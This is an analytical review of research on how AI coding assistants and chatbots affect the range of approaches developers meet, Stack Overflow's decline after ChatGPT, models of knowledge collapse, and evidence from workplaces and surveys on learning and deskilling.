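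Batikas expects coding agents to have a larger effect, because they can add packages to a project themselves. So far, they seldom do. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects and found that only 1.3% added a new package. The agents' code loaded 3,988 different external packages, which Twist and Zhang consider surprisingly diverse. However, this count is weak evidence that agents choose widely when they are free to choose, because the changes were spread over 1,832 projects, many of which must already have had packages of their own, and the study didn't compare agents with human developers.

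Individual developers may be widening their range of approaches. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million contributions to open-source projects. They estimate that a developer who uses AI for 29% of her code, the American average at the end of 2024, tries 2.7% more new combinations of libraries than she would without it. The gain was almost entirely among senior developers.

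This is compatible with Batikas's result, because each developer could use a wider range of libraries while the group as a whole used a narrower one. Daniotti and colleagues' estimate changed little when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so developers may be trying libraries that are new to them but already widely used.

There is little sign yet that established package authors are pulling further ahead. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found no detectable change after ChatGPT's release in how strongly success depends on who the author is. Over a longer period, there might be fewer packages to choose from. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) makes this theoretical prediction using an economic model in which developers who work through an AI engage less with the projects whose code they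 use, so maintainers get less in return and share less.

### Which websites and brands get attention

Browsing records show which sites people visit, but not how many approaches they find there. The two main studies disagree. London Business School's *How GenAI is changing the way consumers behave online* describes research by Padilla, Lam and colleagues on 2,014 American households that had adopted LLMs by the end of 2023. Twenty weeks after adoption, traditional searches had fallen by more than 20%, although the researchers had thought LLMs might increase searches and site visits by making the first step of a search more efficient. Smaller websites lost visits while the most visited ones did not, so attention became more concentrated.

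Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, followed 4,394 Americans who started using LLMs between August 2023 and January 2024. They visited more distinct websites per week for most of the 12 weeks after they started. They also searched more, but only briefly.

The studies may not conflict much on searches, because Padilla and colleagues saw a decline that began slowly, and the estimates by Gholami and colleagues are very imprecise from about the eighth week. The results on websites are harder to reconcile, although a person can visit more sites overall and still visit small ones less often. People may also start using a chatbot because they have a big project, such as planning a move, that would have led them to visit more sites anyway. Gholami and colleagues therefore describe their findings as changes around the time of adoption, not as effects of the chatbot.

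Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 people in 2025. Among those who used LLMs, sessions with only a chatbot reached about 6 websites on average, sessions with only a search engine reached 17, and sessions with both reached 21. These averages are not strong evidence of individual narrowing, because the gap between chatbot and search sessions largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for session length and compared each person's sessions with one another. Chatbot sessions then reached about as many sites as search sessions, and sessions with both reached about two more.

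In the five minutes after a query, people's visits were about equally concentrated with either tool, at 0.639 for LLMs and 0.644 for search on the sum-of-squares scale from the invented example. Parts of the paper describe the traffic from LLMs as less concentrated, but the gap is too small to support that. The figures also seem to measure how each person's own visits were spread, since 0.64 would be implausibly high for the combined web traffic of hundreds of people. They therefore can't show whether many users end up on the same few sites.

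A chatbot can redirect shoppers' attention without clearly reducing variety. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, while others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People with a chatbot spent more, especially those with the steering version, but their purchases were not rated higher.

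Zac and Gal attribute this partly to which products people see. Shopping search tends to list best sellers first, whereas the chatbots drew attention to established brands. In simulations, a few of these brands received most of the top recommendations. That could make it harder for new brands to get noticed, but a list of best sellers also puts them at a disadvantage. The experiment shows a shift from one kind of popular product to another, but not necessarily that shoppers considered fewer products.

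### How varied search really is

Search engines and forums also steer people toward certain answers. People tend to open the first few results, and on Stack Overflow they can use the accepted answer and the votes to choose which fix to copy. The invented example assumes that the search engine's chances of returning each fix are fairly even. If the chances for the five fixes were instead 70%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 3%, ten searches would turn up about 3.0 different fixes on average, not much more than the assistant's 2.5.

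The example also assumes that each lookup turns up one fix. A page of search results often shows several, including some the developer wasn't looking for. An assistant can list all five in a single reply, but it usually does so only if she asks.

Models can name alternatives that they don't use by default. When Twist and colleagues asked models to rank the best languages for the demanding projects, only 7 of 40 top recommendations matched the language that the model used most. Claude Code never made GitLab CI or CircleCI its main choice, but it named each of them as an alternative 14 times. A developer who asks for options may therefore see approaches that wouldn't appear if they only asked for a fix.

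Many people won't think to ask a chatbot for several options, judging by the narrow first queries of the ChatGPT users in the study by Mittal and colleagues. If everyone who does ask gets the same three options, each person no longer meets fewer approaches, but the group as a whole still may.

The evidence on whether working developers meet fewer approaches with chatbots is indirect. Saghi and colleagues tested students, while Batikas and Burtch studied real projects and contest entries but couldn't observe what developers had looked up or which options they had rejected. None of these studies recorded the approaches professionals came across when solving the same problem with a chatbot and with a search engine or forum. Researchers could measure this from screen recordings, like those METR made of the developers it studied, by counting the fixes each person read about before choosing one.

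## What happened to question forums after ChatGPT

Researchers rarely see what developers look up, but they can see what developers ask on public question forums. Developers now ask very few questions on Stack Overflow. Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying a copy of its database. The counts below come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article with data up to October 24, 2026.

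| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

October had 808 questions by the 24th, so it was on course for about 1,040. Readers can easily mistake a partial month's count for a further collapse. When PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reported on the same data in August, the latest entry was 40 questions, for a month that had barely begun.

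Counts for complete months also change with the date of the query. PPC Land gives 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,442 for July 2026, while KIberblick gives 4,166 and 1,175. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total can keep shrinking long after the month ends. That may be why *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 for December 2024, over 7,000 more than either of the others. Deletion can't explain why the total for December 2025 went up, and the cause is unclear. These differences are small compared with the fall of more than 99% since 2014.

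### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The first careful estimate is in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less able to switch to ChatGPT or had less reason to. Two were programming forums, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and China's SegmentFault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although some people there used it anyway. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university-level and research-level mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time.

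The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in posts on Stack Overflow with the change on the comparison sites over the same weeks. For example, if posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% on the comparison sites, the relative fall would be 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%. Holidays and other events that affect all the sites equally cancel out. The method assumes that the sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, and they had followed fairly similar trends during the 48 weeks before its release.

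Over the next six months, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 24%). The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, a drop that would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate of decline.

"Posts" here means questions and answers together. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, but the confidence interval just includes zero, so the study is stronger evidence that posts fell than that questions did, at least in those first months.

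Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. In the example above, if ChatGPT had caused the whole 5% fall on those sites, its effect on Stack Overflow would be 20%, not 16%. Posts that people secretly wrote with ChatGPT would also hide part of the decline.

However, this reasoning only covers errors in one direction. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release, and *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) cites research finding that such bans on Stack Exchange reduced the number and quality of posts. The ban may therefore have caused some of the fall, rather than people preferring a chatbot. The researchers couldn't extend their comparison past May 2023, because good models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics.

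Burtch and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a synthetic control, which uses other data to estimate how posting would have developed without ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that, in this study, posting fell by about 20% within 15 weeks. The study found no measurable fall in similar communities on Reddit. *AI Rules?* (2024) cites a possible reason, that people go to Reddit to socialise as well as to get information. The Reddit result also makes it less likely that posting fell elsewhere simply because programmers needed less help that winter.

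The losses extended beyond poor questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured a post's quality by the votes it had received after five weeks. If people had mainly taken bad questions to ChatGPT, the share of posts with negative scores should have dropped, but it stayed flat. Votes are a crude measure of quality and a poor guide to how hard a question was.

Posts tended to fall more for popular programming languages, as measured by the number of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub (a correlation of −0.45 across 69 languages). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest falls. Chatbots have more training data on popular languages, so they probably answer questions about them better. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics cards, rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this reflects growing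 interest in AI.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was losing questions long before chatbots competed with it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. According to PPC Land's yearly totals, users asked 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, a fall of about 8% a year. The total then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, when users asked 108,981 questions. At the earlier rate of decline, they would have asked about 1.04 million that year.

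Many developers blame the site's moderation. KIberblick reports complaints that moderators closed questions too quickly, dismissed them as duplicates and were harsh with beginners. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Developers also had other places to go. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes how some began around 2020 to join programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed, and how others turned to video. Another possible reason is that the site already has 24 million questions, which leaves fewer obvious ones to ask.

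These causes fit the slow decline but not the sudden drop after November 2022, unless moderation became much stricter just then. They also don't explain why Python lost more than less popular languages. But bad moderation may have made the drop larger. In 2023, a beginner whose question was closed as a duplicate could ask a chatbot instead, while in 2019 she had few alternatives. If moderation did add to the drop in this way, the loss can't be divided neatly between AI and moderation, because each increased the other's effect.

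*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* argues that AI sped up the decline but wasn't its only cause. That seems right, although one piece of the paper's evidence doesn't support it. The paper dates Stack Overflow's layoff of 28% of its staff to before the AI trend, but the layoffs came in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

The causes of the later falls are even harder to separate. Moderators went on strike in 2023 over the site's policy on AI-written posts, and in 2024 users protested against a deal that gave OpenAI access to their answers. As a forum shrinks, there are also fewer people to answer questions and replies take longer, which gives users another reason to ask a chatbot.

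### Who stopped posting

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated the fall separately for people with different amounts of experience on the site.

| Earlier posts by the same person | Posts per week before ChatGPT | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | Almost 20,000 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 17,500 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 16,000 | 15% |

Activity declined least among first-time posters, which the researchers saw as a limited reason for optimism because a forum needs new people. Burtch and colleagues found the opposite, a sharp fall among new users, and the conflict between the two results remains unresolved.

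Newer work suggests that forums have more trouble keeping newcomers than attracting them. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Du, Li and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. In communities where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by almost half following ChatGPT's release, while activity among committed regulars barely changed. This fits the table, where first posts fell by only 8% but posts by people coming back for the second to eleventh time fell by 22%.

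The evidence on experts is less consistent. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found those with high reputations withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Stack Overflow may have lost experts that smaller communities kept. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that its experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and think answering became less rewarding as fewer people were there to see it.

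### What the remaining questions are like

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) analysed almost six million posts from the two years to May 2023, comparing changes after ChatGPT's release with changes over the same months a year earlier. The average question grew from about 39 lines to about 43.5, and the average answer from about 20.5 lines to 22. The code in questions also got longer.

These changes are small relative to how much posts vary. After adjustment for the previous year's pattern, questions grew by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations and answers by up to 0.05. The largest effect was on the length of code in Python questions, at 0.21 standard deviations.

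The researchers also found a shift from easy questions to ones of medium difficulty, with no clear change in hard ones. They measured difficulty with a program trained on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems. The program classified held-out exercises very accurately, but the data contained each exercise in four programming languages. Unless the researchers kept the four versions together when they split the data, the training set included near-copies of the test exercises. LeetCode exercises are also quite unlike some forum questions, such as why two packages won't install together.

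The change in the topics of Python questions gives some support to the result. Basic data structures fell from 17.8% of questions to 13.0%, while object-oriented programming and graphical interfaces, which students usually learn later, rose from 14.0% to 20.1%.

Even if the remaining questions are harder on average, people may not be asking more hard questions than before. Suppose a forum gets 60 easy questions and 40 medium ones, and people start taking half of the easy ones to chatbots instead. The share of medium questions on the forum rises from 40% to 57%, although there are still 40 of them.

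In its defence, Stack Overflow says in a statement that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones. The average question may be more advanced, but the total number of advanced questions has very probably fallen. Even if all 969 questions asked in September 2026 were advanced, that would be fewer than in November 2022, unless advanced questions made up less than 1% of the total then.

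### What a public thread provides

If the developer with the version conflict posts her question on Stack Overflow, the next person with the same error message can find the thread, compare the answers and their votes, and read a comment warning that the accepted fix stopped working in version 3. If she asks a chatbot instead, the solution stays in her chat history. KIberblick points out that five colleagues may then each ask the same question and get five slightly different answers, without dates or other people's objections.

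Many threads offer less than this. The average question on Stack Overflow has only about 1.5 answers. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* cites research that found most code examples in answers did not compile and a substantial number were insecure. Even before ChatGPT, some knowledge had moved to Discord and Telegram groups, where search engines usually can't find it.

People who answer forum questions also get practice. To explain a version conflict to a stranger, a developer has to recall how the packages depend on each other, and other users will correct her mistakes. The generation effect suggests that this strengthens her own knowledge. SmarterArticles notes that many people who answer questions began by asking basic ones. A developer who takes her basic questions to a chatbot may never start answering other people's.

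But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people learn. A developer who asks a chatbot instead of the forum may get a good explanation of the problem, or may paste in a fix without reading it. Similarly, the fall in long-term newcomers shows that fewer people became regular contributors, but not whether fewer became good programmers. To measure skill, researchers have to test people without help, as Shen and Tamkin did.

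Posting data also leave out people who only read the forums, and they may have lost more than those who used to post. The view counts in the Graz data don't establish how much reading has fallen, because questions gather views for years and recent ones have had less time to do so.

### Models of knowledge collapse

A developer who fixes her problem with a chatbot is usually better off, but she adds nothing that others can find. If everyone does the same, the shared stock of knowledge may shrink, including the part that chatbots learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this possibility and cites Stack Overflow as an example.

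In the model, each person needs general knowledge, which is the same for everyone, and knowledge of her own situation. The developer, for example, might need to know how the packages work and what is on her machine. She chooses how much effort to make. Her effort teaches her about her own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge that the next generation inherits, but she ignores this second effect because her contribution is tiny. The AI provides information only about her own situation, so she has less reason to make an effort. She has more reason when there is more general knowledge, because it helps her use what she learns.

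General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the current stock, N is what this generation's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes, then:

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + N))

The stock, X, is measured as precision, so a higher X means that people's general knowledge is more accurate. With invented figures of 0.1 for Σ² and 5 for both X and N, the stock stays at 5. If AI permanently halves N to 2.5, the stock falls and settles at about 3.9. It collapses only if the smaller stock also makes effort less worthwhile, so that people add even less and the stock shrinks again.

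Whether this continues to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The cost of effort e is e^α/α, so when effort is low, it is proportional to the reward raised to the power 1/(α − 1). The critical value of this power is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. If the power is below 4, a small stock of knowledge always grows again, and complete collapse can't happen however accurate the AI is. If it is above 4, a small stock shrinks to zero, and a sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse from any starting point.

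A 34% cut in the reward for effort seems large for a developer who has to get her program working, but it is easier to imagine for someone who answers strangers' questions for free. Post counts don't show which side of the threshold people are on, because they don't measure how that reward changed. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) likewise stresses that collapse in the model is conditional, which summaries often leave out.

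Complete collapse also depends on the assumption that knowing one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. If it were worth even a little on its own, people would always make some effort, and that effort would produce enough general knowledge as a by-product to keep the stock above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the stock also stays above zero, even when people make no effort, if AI can produce new general knowledge itself. A coding agent already does this in a small way when it runs an installer and records which versions conflict, provided someone publishes the results.

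In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. She argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change its conclusions about stability. On a forum, these would be the veterans who keep answering questions regardless of what newcomers do.

The model also fits Stack Overflow less well than the example suggests. In the model, effort automatically produces public knowledge, but on a forum somebody has to decide to write an answer. A developer can work hard on a bug and tell no one, or publish a fix that an assistant found for her. A fall in posts may therefore mean that people are sharing less of what they learn, even if they are learning as much as before.

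The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy based on the model that would place a temporary moratorium on agentic AI and then permanently cap its accuracy. That is drastic for a danger that depends on so many conditions. A milder remedy is better sharing of what people learn, which in the model always makes them better off and collapse less likely. Teams would help by following KIberblick's advice to write down any solution that took more than five minutes to get from an agent, and to ask questions about open-source projects in public.

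How an AI system pools knowledge may also affect learning. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* and found that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, however it weights its sources. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every case modelled. Replacing several of these with one global system made people's knowledge worse in at least one respect.

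*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) starts from Rogers' paradox, a result in the study of social learning. People can learn for themselves, which takes more effort, or copy others, which is easier but may give them outdated information. Copying works better than learning while few people do it. As more people copy, more of them copy outdated information, until copying works no better than learning and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. The paper treats asking an AI as copying, and adds that information can also go stale because models are trained on text written by other models.

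The paper also describes earlier work by Collins and colleagues, in which the paradox disappears if people can learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. For example, a developer might work out the conflict herself after the installer rejects the chatbot's fix. To do this, she must notice the failure and still have the skill to solve the problem. Collins and colleagues also studied how reliance on AI can erode people's ability to learn.

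## Surveys and workplace records of people who use assistants

Most of the experiments on learning lasted an afternoon or less. Workplace records cover weeks or months of people doing their own jobs, and two large sets of these records suggest that people can learn from an assistant. Surveys include more occupations, but they depend on what people notice about themselves and choose to report.

### New programming languages during Italy's ChatGPT ban

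On March 31, 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy for four weeks. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing the public GitHub activity of developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT stayed available. The data cover 88,022 users, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian developers still had search engines and Stack Overflow, so the study comes close to measuring what a chatbot adds to those tools.

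During the ban, Italian developers' output of new projects and code changes fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. The number of programming languages they used for the first time fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues call this second measure "skill acquisition" and conclude that ChatGPT helps developers learn.

The fall in new languages is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 1%. The number of new languages is also a doubtful measure of skill. A language counts as new when it first appears in a developer's projects, so a developer who pastes in a Rust program written by ChatGPT adds Rust to her record even if she can't read it. During the ban, she would have had to learn some Rust or do without it. The study therefore measured output in unfamiliar languages, which would fall during a ban even if developers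 had learned nothing from ChatGPT.

The fall was 15.2% among the middle half of developers, ranked by time on GitHub. Neither the newest nor the longest-standing quarter showed a significant change. Bonabi and colleagues then sorted the languages by purpose and repeated the analysis for the middle group alone.

| Type of language | Examples | New languages during the ban | Significant at the 10% level or better |
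|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Solidity, Swift | −65% | Yes |
| System programming | C, Rust | −50% | Yes |
| Web development | JavaScript, HTML | −31% | Yes |
| Configuration | Dockerfile, PowerShell | −13% | No |
| General-purpose | Python, Java | +20% | No |
| Templates and markup | TeX, Jinja | +66% | No |
| Scientific computing | R, MATLAB | +122% | No |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that ChatGPT helps most with languages that are complex, change fast or have scattered documentation, and adds little where good documentation and active communities already exist. That is plausible for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, but fits web development less well, because JavaScript and HTML have plenty of documentation and very large communities. They attribute the web result to the difficulty of combining several languages in one application. However, they grouped the languages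 by use, not by quality of documentation, so their explanation came after the results.

The estimate for general-purpose languages is also too imprecise to show that ChatGPT made no difference there. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 72%. When the researchers included developers of all experience levels, only the domain-specific languages showed a significant fall, of about 30%.

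According to Bonabi and colleagues, an earlier study of the same ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of developers' work, and some improvement among the less experienced, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest developers' output fell by 15.2%. They reasonably object that four days is too short to judge software projects, though four weeks is also a short time for learning a language.

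The records also include code reviews, bug reports and discussions, which are public and somewhat like forum exchanges. These did not fall significantly during the ban, but afterwards they were 9.6% above their earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to ChatGPT's return. That is hard to accept, because developers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return should only have restored the earlier level.

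### Support agents when the assistant failed

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who worked by chat for a large business-software company. An assistant built on an OpenAI model suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not.

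Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant, and the less skilled and less experienced gained the most. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. These figures measure output with the tool, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the phrase "learning curve" because they can't tell whether the new agents were learning or just following suggestions.

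Outages provided a better test of whether agents had come to depend on the assistant, which sometimes stopped working for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, whereas dependent agents should have been slower. The improvement grew with use. Agents who had used the assistant for one month were hardly faster, while those who had used it for three months were noticeably faster. In *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson and Li say the outages suggest that the system didn't deskill the workforce.

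The outages come closer to measuring unassisted skill than anything else in these records, but the measure is crude because it shows how long a chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before agents had the assistant, and only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to have done better without help than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the estimates are noisy and that customers may have raised different kinds of problems during outages. Outages also did not affect every agent, so some agents in the comparison may still have been receiving suggestions.

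The outage results also don't separate new agents from veterans, so what the newcomers learned could hide a loss of skill among agents who were already good. There is some reason to suspect such a loss, because the quality of the best agents' chats fell slightly when they had the assistant, even as they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents may have relied on it too much, sending an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

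Agents who followed the suggestions closely in their first month got faster during outages, while those who often ignored them did not. This looks like the reverse of Shen and Tamkin's finding that developers learned least when they left the code to the assistant. The difference may be that support agents have many similar conversations and see at once how the customer reacts, so an agent who has sent a good reply twenty times probably knows it by heart. A developer may not meet the same version conflict again for a year. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may simply have been more eager to improve.

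*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a similar assistant for customer-service agents on Alibaba's shopping platform. The assistant made agents faster but did not reduce customer retrials, the study's objective measure of quality. Customer ratings rose most for agents whose ratings were initially lowest and fell for those whose ratings were initially highest, which again suggests that assistants do little for the best workers. The study measured the agents' output and customers' ratings but not what the agents could do alone, and it leaves deskilling to future research.

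### What people say about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected more than 900 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves.

The survey measured how hard people believed they had thought and did not test how well they could think, though many readers took it as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. The link between confidence in AI and less thinking may also come from differences between tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a thank-you note has good reason to trust it and little to think critically about. If she asks it to interpret a contract, she has less reason to trust it and more to check. A survey would then link confidence with less thinking even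 if everyone had thought as much as each task required.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times in about six months to see whether people change over time. Each wave also included the same four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to maximising a profit under constraints.

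| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Used AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Believed they could solve difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Believed they could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Correct answers to the four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |

Hümmer and colleagues see a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how well they can verify its answers, but their numbers are too small to establish this. In the first wave, 18 of 21 people were confident about checking answers, compared with 15 of 22 in the third. Some participants dropped out between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the averages may have changed because different people answered. The study had no control group.

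The study by Hümmer and colleagues recorded participants' beliefs and output. The share of correct answers barely changed, but it doesn't measure unassisted skill because participants could use ChatGPT on the problems. In the third wave, 94% of people thought their answer to the hardest problem was correct, but only 48% of answers were. The two percentages probably describe different groups, since 94% fits 15 people out of 16 but no whole number of the study's 23 participants.

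The survey shows how people can use a chatbot alongside web search rather than in place of it. In the third wave, nearly everyone still used the internet to solve problems. The most common routine for hard problems was to think first, then search the web, and then ask ChatGPT. Nine of the 23 people in the third wave chose it, compared with three of the 21 in the first.

### How developers learn and whom they ask

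Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, published in October, is the newest large survey of developers, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company looked more closely at learning in a smaller February survey designed with OpenAI. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 64% of the almost 900 users who responded used AI to learn, compared with 44% in the 2025 annual survey and 37% in 2024.

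Less experienced developers were more likely to start with AI. It was the first step for 36% of early-career developers and 39% of those in mid-career, while experienced developers were about equally likely to start with AI (29%) or technical documentation (30%). Only 1% of respondents relied on AI alone, and half used both AI and Stack Overflow. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 75% of developers gave distrust of AI's answers as a reason they would still ask another person for help if AI could do most coding.

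These figures probably overstate how many developers still combine the old and new methods. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Developers who stopped visiting the site because they had ChatGPT are unlikely to see the questionnaire.

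The share of developers who said they had used eight or more resources to learn fell from about 49% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 7% in February 2026. A change in the questionnaire is a more likely cause than a sudden narrowing in how people learn. Nearly all of the fall came in a single year, Stack Overflow had to adjust the 2024 answers to match the later questions, and the share also fell among developers who did not use AI.

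*Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) surveyed 131 software professionals about using LLMs for coding. Participants said the benefits included faster learning, higher productivity and less mental effort. About 88% rated LLMs as very or extremely effective for coding efficiency, and nobody rated them ineffective. Most said they adapted the model's code or asked it for explanations, and a minority said they pasted its code in directly.

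Santos and colleagues surveyed what developers believe about LLMs, but they recruited only people who had used them, which skewed the sample towards people who believe LLMs help. They received 297 responses and excluded 119 people who did not finish and 47 who failed the screening questions. The survey is useful as a list of benefits that users see, but it can't show how many developers learn faster or whether they retain what they learn.

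### Clinicians' fear of losing skills

Health workers seem more worried. In a 2026 survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned that relying too much on AI could erode skills. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly three-quarters of doctors and 70% of nurses now use AI at work at least once a week, up from 38% and 46% a year earlier.

The survey measured fear of losing skills, but it is not clear whose skills the respondents feared for. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes them as worried about losing their own. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* describes a belief that deskilling will be among the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. A doctor can believe that about her profession, or about younger colleagues, while feeling confident in her own skills. In fact,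 73% of clinicians said they were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source.

Among patients, 68% were concerned about deskilling, nearly the same share as among clinicians. Patients can't observe whether their doctors are losing skills, so much of their concern must come from what they have read or heard. Wolters Kluwer also has an interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that it names as one of the sources clinicians use to check AI's answers.

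A change in the share of clinicians who report this fear in a survey, such as a rise from 70% to 80%, would not show whether anyone had become less skilled or whether the danger had passed. The fear may still be justified, and clinicians may have noticed real changes in their own work.

### Why self-reports can mislead in both directions

People can overrate how much an assistant helps them, as the developers in METR's study did when they judged their own speed. Learning is harder to judge than speed, because people easily mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding. A developer who always has an assistant never finds out whether she could resolve a version conflict alone, so she may keep believing she can.

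They can also underrate it, as the Middlebury students with access to AI seem to have done. Someone who now puts less effort into a task may report thinking less when she has only stopped doing the tedious parts. After reading about deskilling, she may blame ChatGPT when she forgets a command she would have forgotten anyway.

Some people in the study by Hümmer and colleagues doubted that they could check difficult answers. They may have been losing the ability, or a chatbot may have misled them a few times and left them with a more realistic view of an ability that hadn't changed. Only a test of whether they could spot wrong answers would show which explanation is right, and the study did not include one.

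### Who uses assistants most

Even a survey with a good test of skill would have trouble showing how assistants affect it, because heavy users already differ from light users. In Stack Overflow's February survey, 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 56% of experienced ones. Suppose a survey reaches equal numbers of each, the early-career developers score 40 on a test without AI, the experienced ones score 80, and AI has no effect on skill. Daily users would still average about 58 and everyone else about 63, because early-career developers make up a larger share of the daily users.

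Researchers can adjust for experience, which is easy to record, but motivation is harder to record. Among developers who did not use AI to learn, 35% said that lack of time held them back from learning, compared with 7% of those who did. AI may save time, or people with no time to learn may never try it. If keen learners take up assistants sooner, comparing users with non-users will make assistants look better for learning than they are.

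In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. People may come to trust a tool by using it, use it because they already trust it, or do both because it suits their work. A survey that asks each person once can't separate these possibilities, and neither can the survey by Lee and colleagues.

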